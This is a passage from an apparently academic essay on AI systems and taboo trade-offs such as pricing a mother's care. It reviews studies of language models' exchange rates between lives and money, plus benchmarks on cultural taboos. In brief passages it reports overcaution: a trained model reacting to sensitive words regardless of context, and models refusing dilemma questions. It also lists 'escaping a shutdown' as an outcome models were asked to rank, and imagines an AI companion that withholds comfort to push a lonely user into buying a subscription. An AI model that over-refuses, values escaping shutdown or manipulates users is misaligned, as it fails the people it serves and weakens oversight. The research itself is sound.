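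Under the consequentialist reply, AI designers would weigh the costs and benefits of different ways of responding, then build a system that answers questions about families without doing that calculation. No price would come up in the conversation, but people might object if they learned that the designers had made the comparison.

### Three repairs

**Making the relationship part of the utility function.** Utility theory does not limit what an outcome may include, so designers can treat "$5,000 gained by neglecting one's mother" as a different outcome from "$5,000 gained" and give it a very low utility. The system will then usually recommend what a devoted child would do, which hides the fact that it is still weighing the mother's care against money. It recommends against neglect because the penalty is larger than the gain, like a husband who saves his wife because being married to him earns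 her enough extra points. Unless the designers limit what money can add, a large enough sum will reverse the recommendation.

This repair also weakens the original argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that if outcomes can include anything that matters to an agent, almost any behaviour counts as maximising utility. In that case, knowing that a system maximises utility would not help us predict whom it will offend. A more thorough repair would make the system choose how to reason based on the relationship, so that it never compares a mother's care with money. This would remove the violation, but the system would no longer reason about everything in costs and benefits.

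**Strict priority rules.** A designer could tell the system to compare options by the care a parent receives, and to consider money only when the care is exactly equal. No amount of money would then make up for a minute less of care, so there would be no exchange rate between them. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries also order words by the first letter and then the second. *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*, a set of answers to economics exercises, quotes a reference work as stating that such a ranking involves "no trade-offs".

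The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that, in general, no utility function that assigns a single real number to each option can represent such a ranking. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose that care can last any length of time and that pay is either $1 or $2. If a utility function existed, then for each length of care, $2 would have a higher utility than $1, and there would be an interval between the two utilities. Since more care always ranks higher, whatever the pay, the interval for a longer time would lie entirely above the interval for a shorter time, so no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each possible length of time would need a different fraction. But all the fractions can go in one numbered list and all the real numbers can't, so there are too few fractions for every length of time to have its own.

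This matters less for a computer, which handles a finite number of options. Suppose care comes in whole hours and pay in whole dollars from $0 to $9,999. If we multiply the hours by 10,000 and add the dollars, the option with more care always gets the higher number. The formula implies an exchange rate of $10,000 an hour, but no offer can reach $10,000.

Priority rules remove the exchange rate from the choices they cover, but Fiske and Tetlock class such rules as authority ranking. Under their scheme, switching to priority rules replaces a three-step mismatch with a one-step mismatch, which should offend people less but still offend them. Priority rules also don't meet Williams's objection, since a husband who saves his wife because spouses rank above strangers still has "one thought too many."

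A rule that puts one value strictly first is hard to apply in practice, because almost everything people do has some tiny chance of causing serious harm. A system that put a mother's health strictly first would advise her son not to go to a concert if his absence raised her risk of a fall by one in a billion. The designers could have the system ignore very small risks, but they would then have to decide how much risk to her health is worth taking for a concert, which is the kind of trade-off the rule was meant to prevent.

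An AI system could count people's offence as a cost, much as Smeele and colleagues' model of Dutch insurance choices included a penalty for taboo options. If a plan would save a hospital $500,000 and cause offence that the system values at $300,000, the system would still recommend it. It would then be putting a price on people's outrage as well as on whatever outraged them. The system would also have a reason to conceal the plan, because if nobody found out, there would be no offence to count.

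Fiske and Tetlock describe officials who respond to the same incentive. A workplace safety agency may say it "would never put a price tag on life" while it accepts some deaths to spare businesses the expense of further rules. Of the three repairs, this one most clearly hides the violation. A system that used it would be like a husband who saves his wife because she would be upset if he flipped a coin. But a system that can predict offence could instead use the prediction to ask users how they see the relationship before it answers.

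### An ailing parent and a promotion

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that her mother is ill and that she has been offered a promotion. It would pay $30,000 more a year but take up ten hours a week that she now spends looking after her mother. She asks how much care it is worth giving up.

It is easy to work out an answer purely in money. Over fifty weeks she would lose 500 hours, so the promotion pays $60 for each hour of care she gives up. If a professional carer charges $30 an hour, she could replace all 500 hours for $15,000 and keep the other $15,000, before tax. By this calculation, she should accept unless her own company is worth more than $30 an hour on top of the value of the carer's work.

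The arithmetic is useful, because the daughter might not have realised she could afford a carer. The last step is offensive because it requires her to put a price on keeping her mother company. Fiske and Tetlock quote Raz, who called it "impoverishing" to compare a marriage with an increase in salary. The calculation also leaves out what her mother loses. Utility theory alone cannot compare one person's gain with another's loss, so the system would need a further assumption about how much the mother's loneliness counts against the daughter's income. And a net gain leaves nothing to regret, whereas Williams argued that when two obligations conflict, the one a person fails to meet still applies, so the daughter might be right to take the job and also right to feel bad about it.

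The system could instead answer within the family relationship, asking what her mother needs, who else could help and whether the extra income would make life easier for the family, without putting a value on an hour. This is less likely to offend, but it may not answer her question. In communal sharing, people's obligations to each other are in principle unlimited, so it gives her no way to judge when she has done enough, and she may have asked because she is exhausted. The system would also have to guess her family's implementation rules, since some families take turns providing care and others leave it to the eldest daughter.

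Fiske and Tetlock proposed handling taboo trade-offs with a four-stage procedure they call "pluralizing". They designed it for groups such as a government commission.

1. The group accepts that anger, anxiety and confusion about the trade-off are reasonable, and does not dismiss them as bias.
2. Members agree that they are solving a shared problem, and give examples of how they use each relational model in their own lives.
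3. Each member drafts at least one solution under each of the four models.
4. Members consider why a reasonable person might favour each model, and raise difficulties as questions for the group, not as refutations.

Their example is the shortage of organs for transplant. The communal solution is to appeal to people's common humanity, and the authority solution is a law that requires donation. Under equality matching, people who refuse to donate could not receive an organ, and under market pricing, people could buy and sell organs. The group might then combine several of these, for instance by using a cost-benefit threshold to decide who needs an organ enough to be eligible and a lottery to choose among them.

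The table applies the third stage to the daughter's question.

| Relational model | Draft solution |
|---|---|
| Communal sharing | The family pools its time and money, and whoever is free looks after her mother |
| Authority ranking | Her mother decides what help she wants and from whom |
| Equality matching | The daughter and her siblings take turns |
| Market pricing | The daughter takes the job and pays a carer out of the raise |

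The daughter might combine these by paying a carer on weekdays, taking turns with her brother at weekends and leaving Sunday lunch out of the accounts. Her mother could have the final say on which carer to hire. This plan applies the first answer's arithmetic only to the care the daughter is willing to buy.

The procedure also has weaknesses. Some people will object to seeing a market solution on the list, because even considering a taboo trade-off offends them. Fiske and Tetlock rely on members' commitment to a common purpose to prevent this, but a single user talking to an AI system has made no such commitment. They also offer no test of the procedure. They acknowledge that sceptics may find it cumbersome or think it produces worse solutions than maximising utility. They reply that democratic politics often lets demagogues prevail while cautious politicians avoid the issue, that cost-benefit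 analysis "usually does violence" to distinctions people value for their own sake, and that pluralizing encourages thoughtful public debate.

Someone also has to choose among the drafts, and Fiske and Tetlock hold that no higher model exists for making that choice. If the system scores the four drafts and recommends the one with the highest utility, it has only moved the cost-benefit comparison to a later stage. If it leaves the choice to the daughter, it doesn't need an exchange rate for her mother's company, and she doesn't have to state hers if she has one.

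### The case for comparing openly

Avoiding explicit comparisons can be deadly when resources are scarce. Suppose one government agency spends $10 million for every death it prevents, and another spends $1 million. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would prevent nine more deaths. Nobody will notice this unless someone works out what each agency pays to save a life, and officials who fear being called callous have a strong reason not to. An AI system that published these figures might outrage many people, including some whose lives it would help save.

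Delay can also cause deaths. If the figures in Tetlock and Boettger's drug study are annual, the one-year delay that many participants wanted would cause a net 800 deaths for a drug that saves 900 people and kills 100.

Fiske and Tetlock's account of politics strengthens the case for open comparison. They describe how governments hide taboo trade-offs in obscure committees and agencies, and how opposition parties expose these trade-offs to win votes and then make similar ones in office. They object that cost-benefit analysis overrides distinctions people value, but hidden trade-offs do this just as much, and they also keep the public from objecting.

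Not all of these comparisons are taboo. The agencies can compare how many lives the same money would save without deciding what a life is worth. They need an exchange rate between lives and money only to set the size of the safety budget. Someone has to set it every year, and if nobody states the rate, it will vary from one programme to the next and people will die who could have been saved. But the daughter has only one decision to make, about her mother and a promotion, so her exchange rate doesn't have to be consistent with other decisions, and she loses little by leaving it unstated.

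## Tests of language models and of people's reactions to machines

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude on vast amounts of text and then on examples of good and bad answers. Researchers have to examine the model's choices to find out whether it treats some amount of one good as worth a unit of another.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and told them to choose the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". In one outcome the model receives a pet parrot, and in another AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, and usually repeated it ten times because models do not always give the same answer twice.

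They then looked for numbers that would predict the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities 1.15 apart and spreads of 1, the model should choose the better one about 79 per cent of the time. The larger the language model, the better such numbers predicted its choices. The largest models also rarely went in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1 per cent of sampled triples. This suggests that one ranking can describe most of a large model's answers.

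For goods that come in quantities, the researchers fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of units. By comparing curves, they calculated that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. These are tragic trade-offs, but most people would still find the rates offensive because they believe lives count equally.

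The size of such an exchange rate depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same steepness a, but one lies 1.15 higher. One life from the favoured country is then worth e^(1.15/a) lives from the other. The rate is about 3 to 1 if a is 1 and about 10 to 1 if a is 0.5, even though the model chooses between equal numbers of lives in the same way in both cases. A model whose choices hardly depend on how many people an option saves will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates. In humans, such indifference to quantity is one sign of a protected value.

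The main criticism of the study is that its forced-choice format creates the preferences it reports. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared the value of lives from different countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced GPT-4o to favour one side, and its answers formed a hierarchy of countries. The five-point scale included a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

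Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a preference tend to pick the same letter whichever order the options are in, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. A hierarchy that remains after averaging therefore reflects a real tendency to choose one side. But that tendency may only break ties. A voter who thinks two candidates are equally good may always pick the one from her home town, and if we inferred the strength of her preference from how often she picked that candidate, we would conclude that it was strong. Changing the number of lives should reveal a tie-breaker, but only if the model's choices depend on numbers.

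The question is also ambiguous, because it asks which state of the world the model prefers without specifying that the people in the other option will die. The answer may therefore show which news the model would rather receive, not whom it would sacrifice.

Someone who holds a value sacred will often object when asked to trade it off, and a researcher studying taboo trade-offs would most want to record that objection. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to rank prominent people, companies and countries. It drops refusals from the count, so a method like this can't detect a model that treats some comparisons as forbidden.

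### Rates that change with the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, use the same exchange rates for every task. The models chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving $1 million or escaping a shutdown. They chose either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

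The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, which stayed above going into debt. The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In a related experiment on countries, rewording the question or changing the randomness of the answers made much less difference.

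Some of these rates set money against lives, which makes them taboo. The utility of saving a life, relative to receiving a large sum, varied by a factor of 1.89 between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a life's value in money can nearly double, but that follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the value in dollars must change by more.

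This instability may have come from the models predicting what readers of each kind of text expect. It is not evidence that the models were adapting to relationships, because Fiske's theory predicts a different response when a sister replaces a shop assistant, but not when a Reddit post replaces a school essay.

The rates may also have little influence on what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that the choices of seven newer models fit a single ranking, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to build it. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and other texts for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country. A panel of other models compared the texts without knowing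 which outcome each was written for.

The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to try hard, its text won 76.8 per cent, so the judges could recognise better work. But people ask AI systems for advice more often than they offer them rewards, and a model's ranking of outcomes could affect its advice without affecting its effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict which donations they recommended.

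Language models readily put prices on ordinary inconveniences. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested whether six models would accept amounts between €0.10 and €1,000 in return for an inconvenience such as a long wait. Five set roughly similar prices for waiting an extra hour and for walking an extra five kilometres, which also takes about an hour. Claude and GPT-4o set considerably higher prices than Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek.

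Language models' judgments may be inconsistent even in such routine trade-offs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments about one person's preferences for flights, flats and hotel rooms fit a single scale in dollars. Suppose one flight is worth $500 to a traveller and another $420. Buying the first at $450 leaves a gain of $50, so the second should be equally attractive at $370, however the researcher asks. The models' answers did not fit together like this. A system that reasoned about everything in uniform costs and benefits should be able to give consistent answers about plane tickets.

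### Outcomes or rules?

Moral dilemmas can also show whether models judge actions by their results. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without that reasoning stage. They asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian.

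*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats the comparison with four models and many wordings. GPT-4o had seemed to follow a rule in the trolley problem mainly because it refused to answer questions phrased as "Should I...?" All four models gave the utilitarian answer when asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible. In the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian, but they often refused to answer or opposed pushing the man. A model's refusal to give advice can therefore be mistaken for a moral principle.

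*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares language models' choices in six dilemmas. Nearly all the models broke the relevant rule in the trolley problem and in dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise, but nearly all followed it in one about a doctor. Their choices depended more on the dilemma than on the model. This is compatible with cost-benefit reasoning, because breaking a rule may do more harm in some cases than in others. The study also found that models' justifications were a poor guide to their choices, so a model's explanation that it put someone's dignity first is weak evidence that it did not weigh dignity against something else.

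How models balance honesty against kindness also depends on their instructions. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models reply to someone who has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. The models chose from eight phrases such as "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Telling a model to pursue one goal shifted its weights toward that goal, and the shift was larger than in people given the same instruction. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative. If this carries over to taboo trade-offs, such models may be more likely to give a number when asked for a price.

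These studies give little support to the idea that today's models apply one set of exchange rates to everything. But their answers can still offend people. A model can offend a daughter by telling her that her mother's company is worth $40 an hour, even if it would have said $75 in a school essay.

### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

No published study appears to have tested how language models price the same thing across Fiske's four kinds of relationship, or how much their answers offend people. Two recent benchmarks come close in different ways.

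*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Fiske's four relational models to generate social situations. Each of its 5,702 scenarios draws on one of the four or on none, along with other features such as formality. Fifteen language models played a character in these scenes, and trained human judges compared their replies. The judges commented mostly on behaviour. The language models often recognised what other characters felt but failed to calm a conflict or repair a friendship. Those that did well with families did not necessarily do well with friends or bosses. But the scenarios were not designed to test whether a language model puts a price on anything, so we can learn little about taboo trade-offs from a good score.

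*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CulShield, a collection of 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One example is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked language models three kinds of question in English, Chinese and Spanish.

- Direct questions ask whether an act is acceptable, such as giving a Chinese man a green hat.
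- Trap questions take the act for granted in an ordinary request, and a good reply has to notice the problem.
- Control questions move the act to a place where it is harmless, such as giving a green hat to a Saudi.

In English, GPT-4o-mini answered 76 per cent of the direct questions correctly but gave an offensive reply to 71 per cent of the trap questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave offensive replies to 87 per cent of the trap questions. In an analysis of individual taboos, GPT-4o-mini recognised but violated 68 per cent, and recognised and respected 27 per cent. It therefore recognised 95 per cent of the taboos, far more than its score on the direct questions, so the size of the gap between its knowledge and its behaviour depends partly on how one measures knowledge.

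Training can reduce offensive replies but may make models overcautious. After training on trap questions alone, the small model Qwen3-8B gave offensive replies 22 per cent of the time, down from 67.5 per cent. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 76 to 69 per cent because it reacted to sensitive words regardless of context. Adding questions about people's values from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to the training reduced this side effect.

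CulShield bears on relationships only indirectly. Many of its taboos concern presents, food and gestures, and it sorts them by country rather than by relationship. A green hat is offensive because of what it symbolises, regardless of its price. The models tested are also well behind the best ones now available, and another model, GPT-4o, wrote the trap questions and graded the replies, though its grades agreed well with those of human annotators. The distinction between asking a model about a taboo and giving it a task that would break one still applies to relationships. A model might explain why people shouldn't bill their mothers, yet format such an invoice when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

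### A direct test

A proper test would keep the favour the same and change only who does it. An hour of career advice would work as the favour, because it is legal, harms nobody and can come from almost anyone.

| Relational model | Who gives the advice | Reply if the system prices everything | Reply if it follows the usual boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | The user's mother | A sum of money | Suggests thanking her |
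| Authority ranking | A respected elder | A sum of money | Suggests a mark of respect |
| Equality matching | A colleague who trades favours with the user | A sum of money | Suggests an hour's help in return |
| Market pricing | A career coach | A sum of money | A sum of money |

In the explicit version, the user asks what the hour is worth. In the implicit version, the user is adding up the costs of changing jobs and asks the model to fill in a fair amount for the advice. The test would have four stages.

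1. In each of several countries, one group of people says how the four relationships work and which kinds of return are appropriate. They do this before anyone sees the models' replies, which avoids the circular reasoning that threatens Fiske and Tetlock's theory.
2. The language models answer both versions in the local language, with each request set in several different tasks, because exchange rates change so much from one task to another.
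3. Trained readers sort the replies by type.
4. A separate group in the same country rates how offensive each reply is, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

With 20 different favours, four relationships, two versions and five countries, each model would get 800 requests, before repeating them in different tasks.

For the third stage, researchers could adapt the categories that *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses to sort replies to requests that conflict with a model's values. A model may comply fully, comply while disowning the content, comply in part, refuse but offer an alternative, refuse flatly, or do something else, such as ask for clarification. Replies that comply but disown the content would be especially informative, because researchers could use them to test whether people object to the comparison itself or only to a speaker who seems to believe in it. For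 example, a model might write that no sum could capture a mother's advice and then suggest $60.

People, rather than language models, would have to do the rating. Wang and colleagues found that individual human judges matched an expert verdict on social scenarios 84 per cent of the time, compared with 43 to 45 per cent for four leading language models.

The career coach is the control, because a model that won't price even the coach's time is avoiding money altogether rather than responding to the relationship. If people find a price for the colleague's hour as offensive as one for the mother's, a simple division between market and non-market relationships would explain the results as well as Fiske's four models do. The researchers would also need a second set of requests with higher stakes, such as a kidney or a vote, since people may not mind a price for an hour of advice from anyone.

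### What developers ask for

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgment. It asks Claude to weigh values such as privacy, personal autonomy and the welfare of vulnerable people, and to consider how likely, severe and reversible a possible harm is. But it also sets a short list of hard constraints that no benefit can outweigh, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon. Honesty is not on the list, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat it almost as strictly. So if Claude did use an exchange rate to reach its advice, it should not invent a nicer reason when a user asks.

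OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also sets boundaries that instructions can't override, and expects models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

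Anthropic's hard constraints concern catastrophes and grave crimes, so Claude has to use its judgment when asked to put a price on a mother's company. That judgment need not involve an exchange rate, since a good friend considers both a mother's loneliness and a daughter's career without converting one into the other. OpenAI's approach creates a tension when a user asks for a figure, because the instruction favours giving one, while care for the user may favour asking why she wants it. Only tests like the one above can show whether models resolve this tactfully.

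### Are people less outraged when a machine does it?

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about companies whose hiring favoured men. People were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, when an algorithm rather than a person had made the decisions. The researchers attributed the difference to people's belief that an algorithm is less likely to be motivated by prejudice.

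Comparing reactions to people and algorithms could also help separate the rival explanations of outrage at taboo trade-offs, although discrimination in hiring does not put a price on something sacred. If an algorithm, rather than the hospital director Robert, decided to spend $1,000,000 on equipment instead of on Johnny's liver, the boy would still die and the hospital would still have weighed his life against money. If people are angry about the harm, the mismatch or the loss of something priceless, they should be about as angry as before. If they are angry because only a callous person could make such a choice, they should be less angry, or should direct their anger at whoever installed the algorithm. The findings on hiring suggest that character accounts for at least part of the outrage.

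In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving or war, even when the results were good. They linked this aversion to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People might therefore see a hospital that let an algorithm decide Johnny's case as less cruel but more negligent.

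People seem to expect machines to calculate. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, gave people a version of the trolley problem set in a mine, with either a human or a robot in control. People expected the robot more than the human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. In Fiske's terms, people may apply market pricing to a machine's decisions by default. But the dilemma weighed lives only against other lives, so the study does not show that people would accept a robot that weighed a life against money.

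A machine could violate a relationship that nobody thinks it is in. People were outraged at Robert even though he was not Johnny's father. Similarly, an AI system that puts a price on a mother's company applies the wrong terms to the relationship between mother and daughter, even though it does not belong to the family. But its answer may not be an insult. A son who asks for the bill at Thanksgiving suggests that he does not love his mother. The same suggestion from a machine does not carry that meaning, because the machine has no love to withhold. The daughter might find its answer crass without feeling betrayed, and be angry instead at a brother who forwarded it to the family.

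The situation changes when people do see themselves as having a relationship with the machine. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right norms for an AI system depend on its role, such as assistant, tutor, therapist or romantic partner. People expect different mixtures of care, hierarchy, exchange and sexual or romantic attachment from different human relationships, and they may have similar expectations of an AI system in these roles. The paper also points out relevant differences between machines and people. For example, an AI system does not get tired, so a user has less reason to worry about taking up too much of its time.

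On this view, a tutoring program can charge by the hour without offending anyone. But an AI companion might tell a lonely user for months how much it cares, then ask him to buy a more expensive subscription before it will comfort him. That is much closer to the mother who bills her child. The user may be hurt even if he knows that a company runs the companion and has to be paid.
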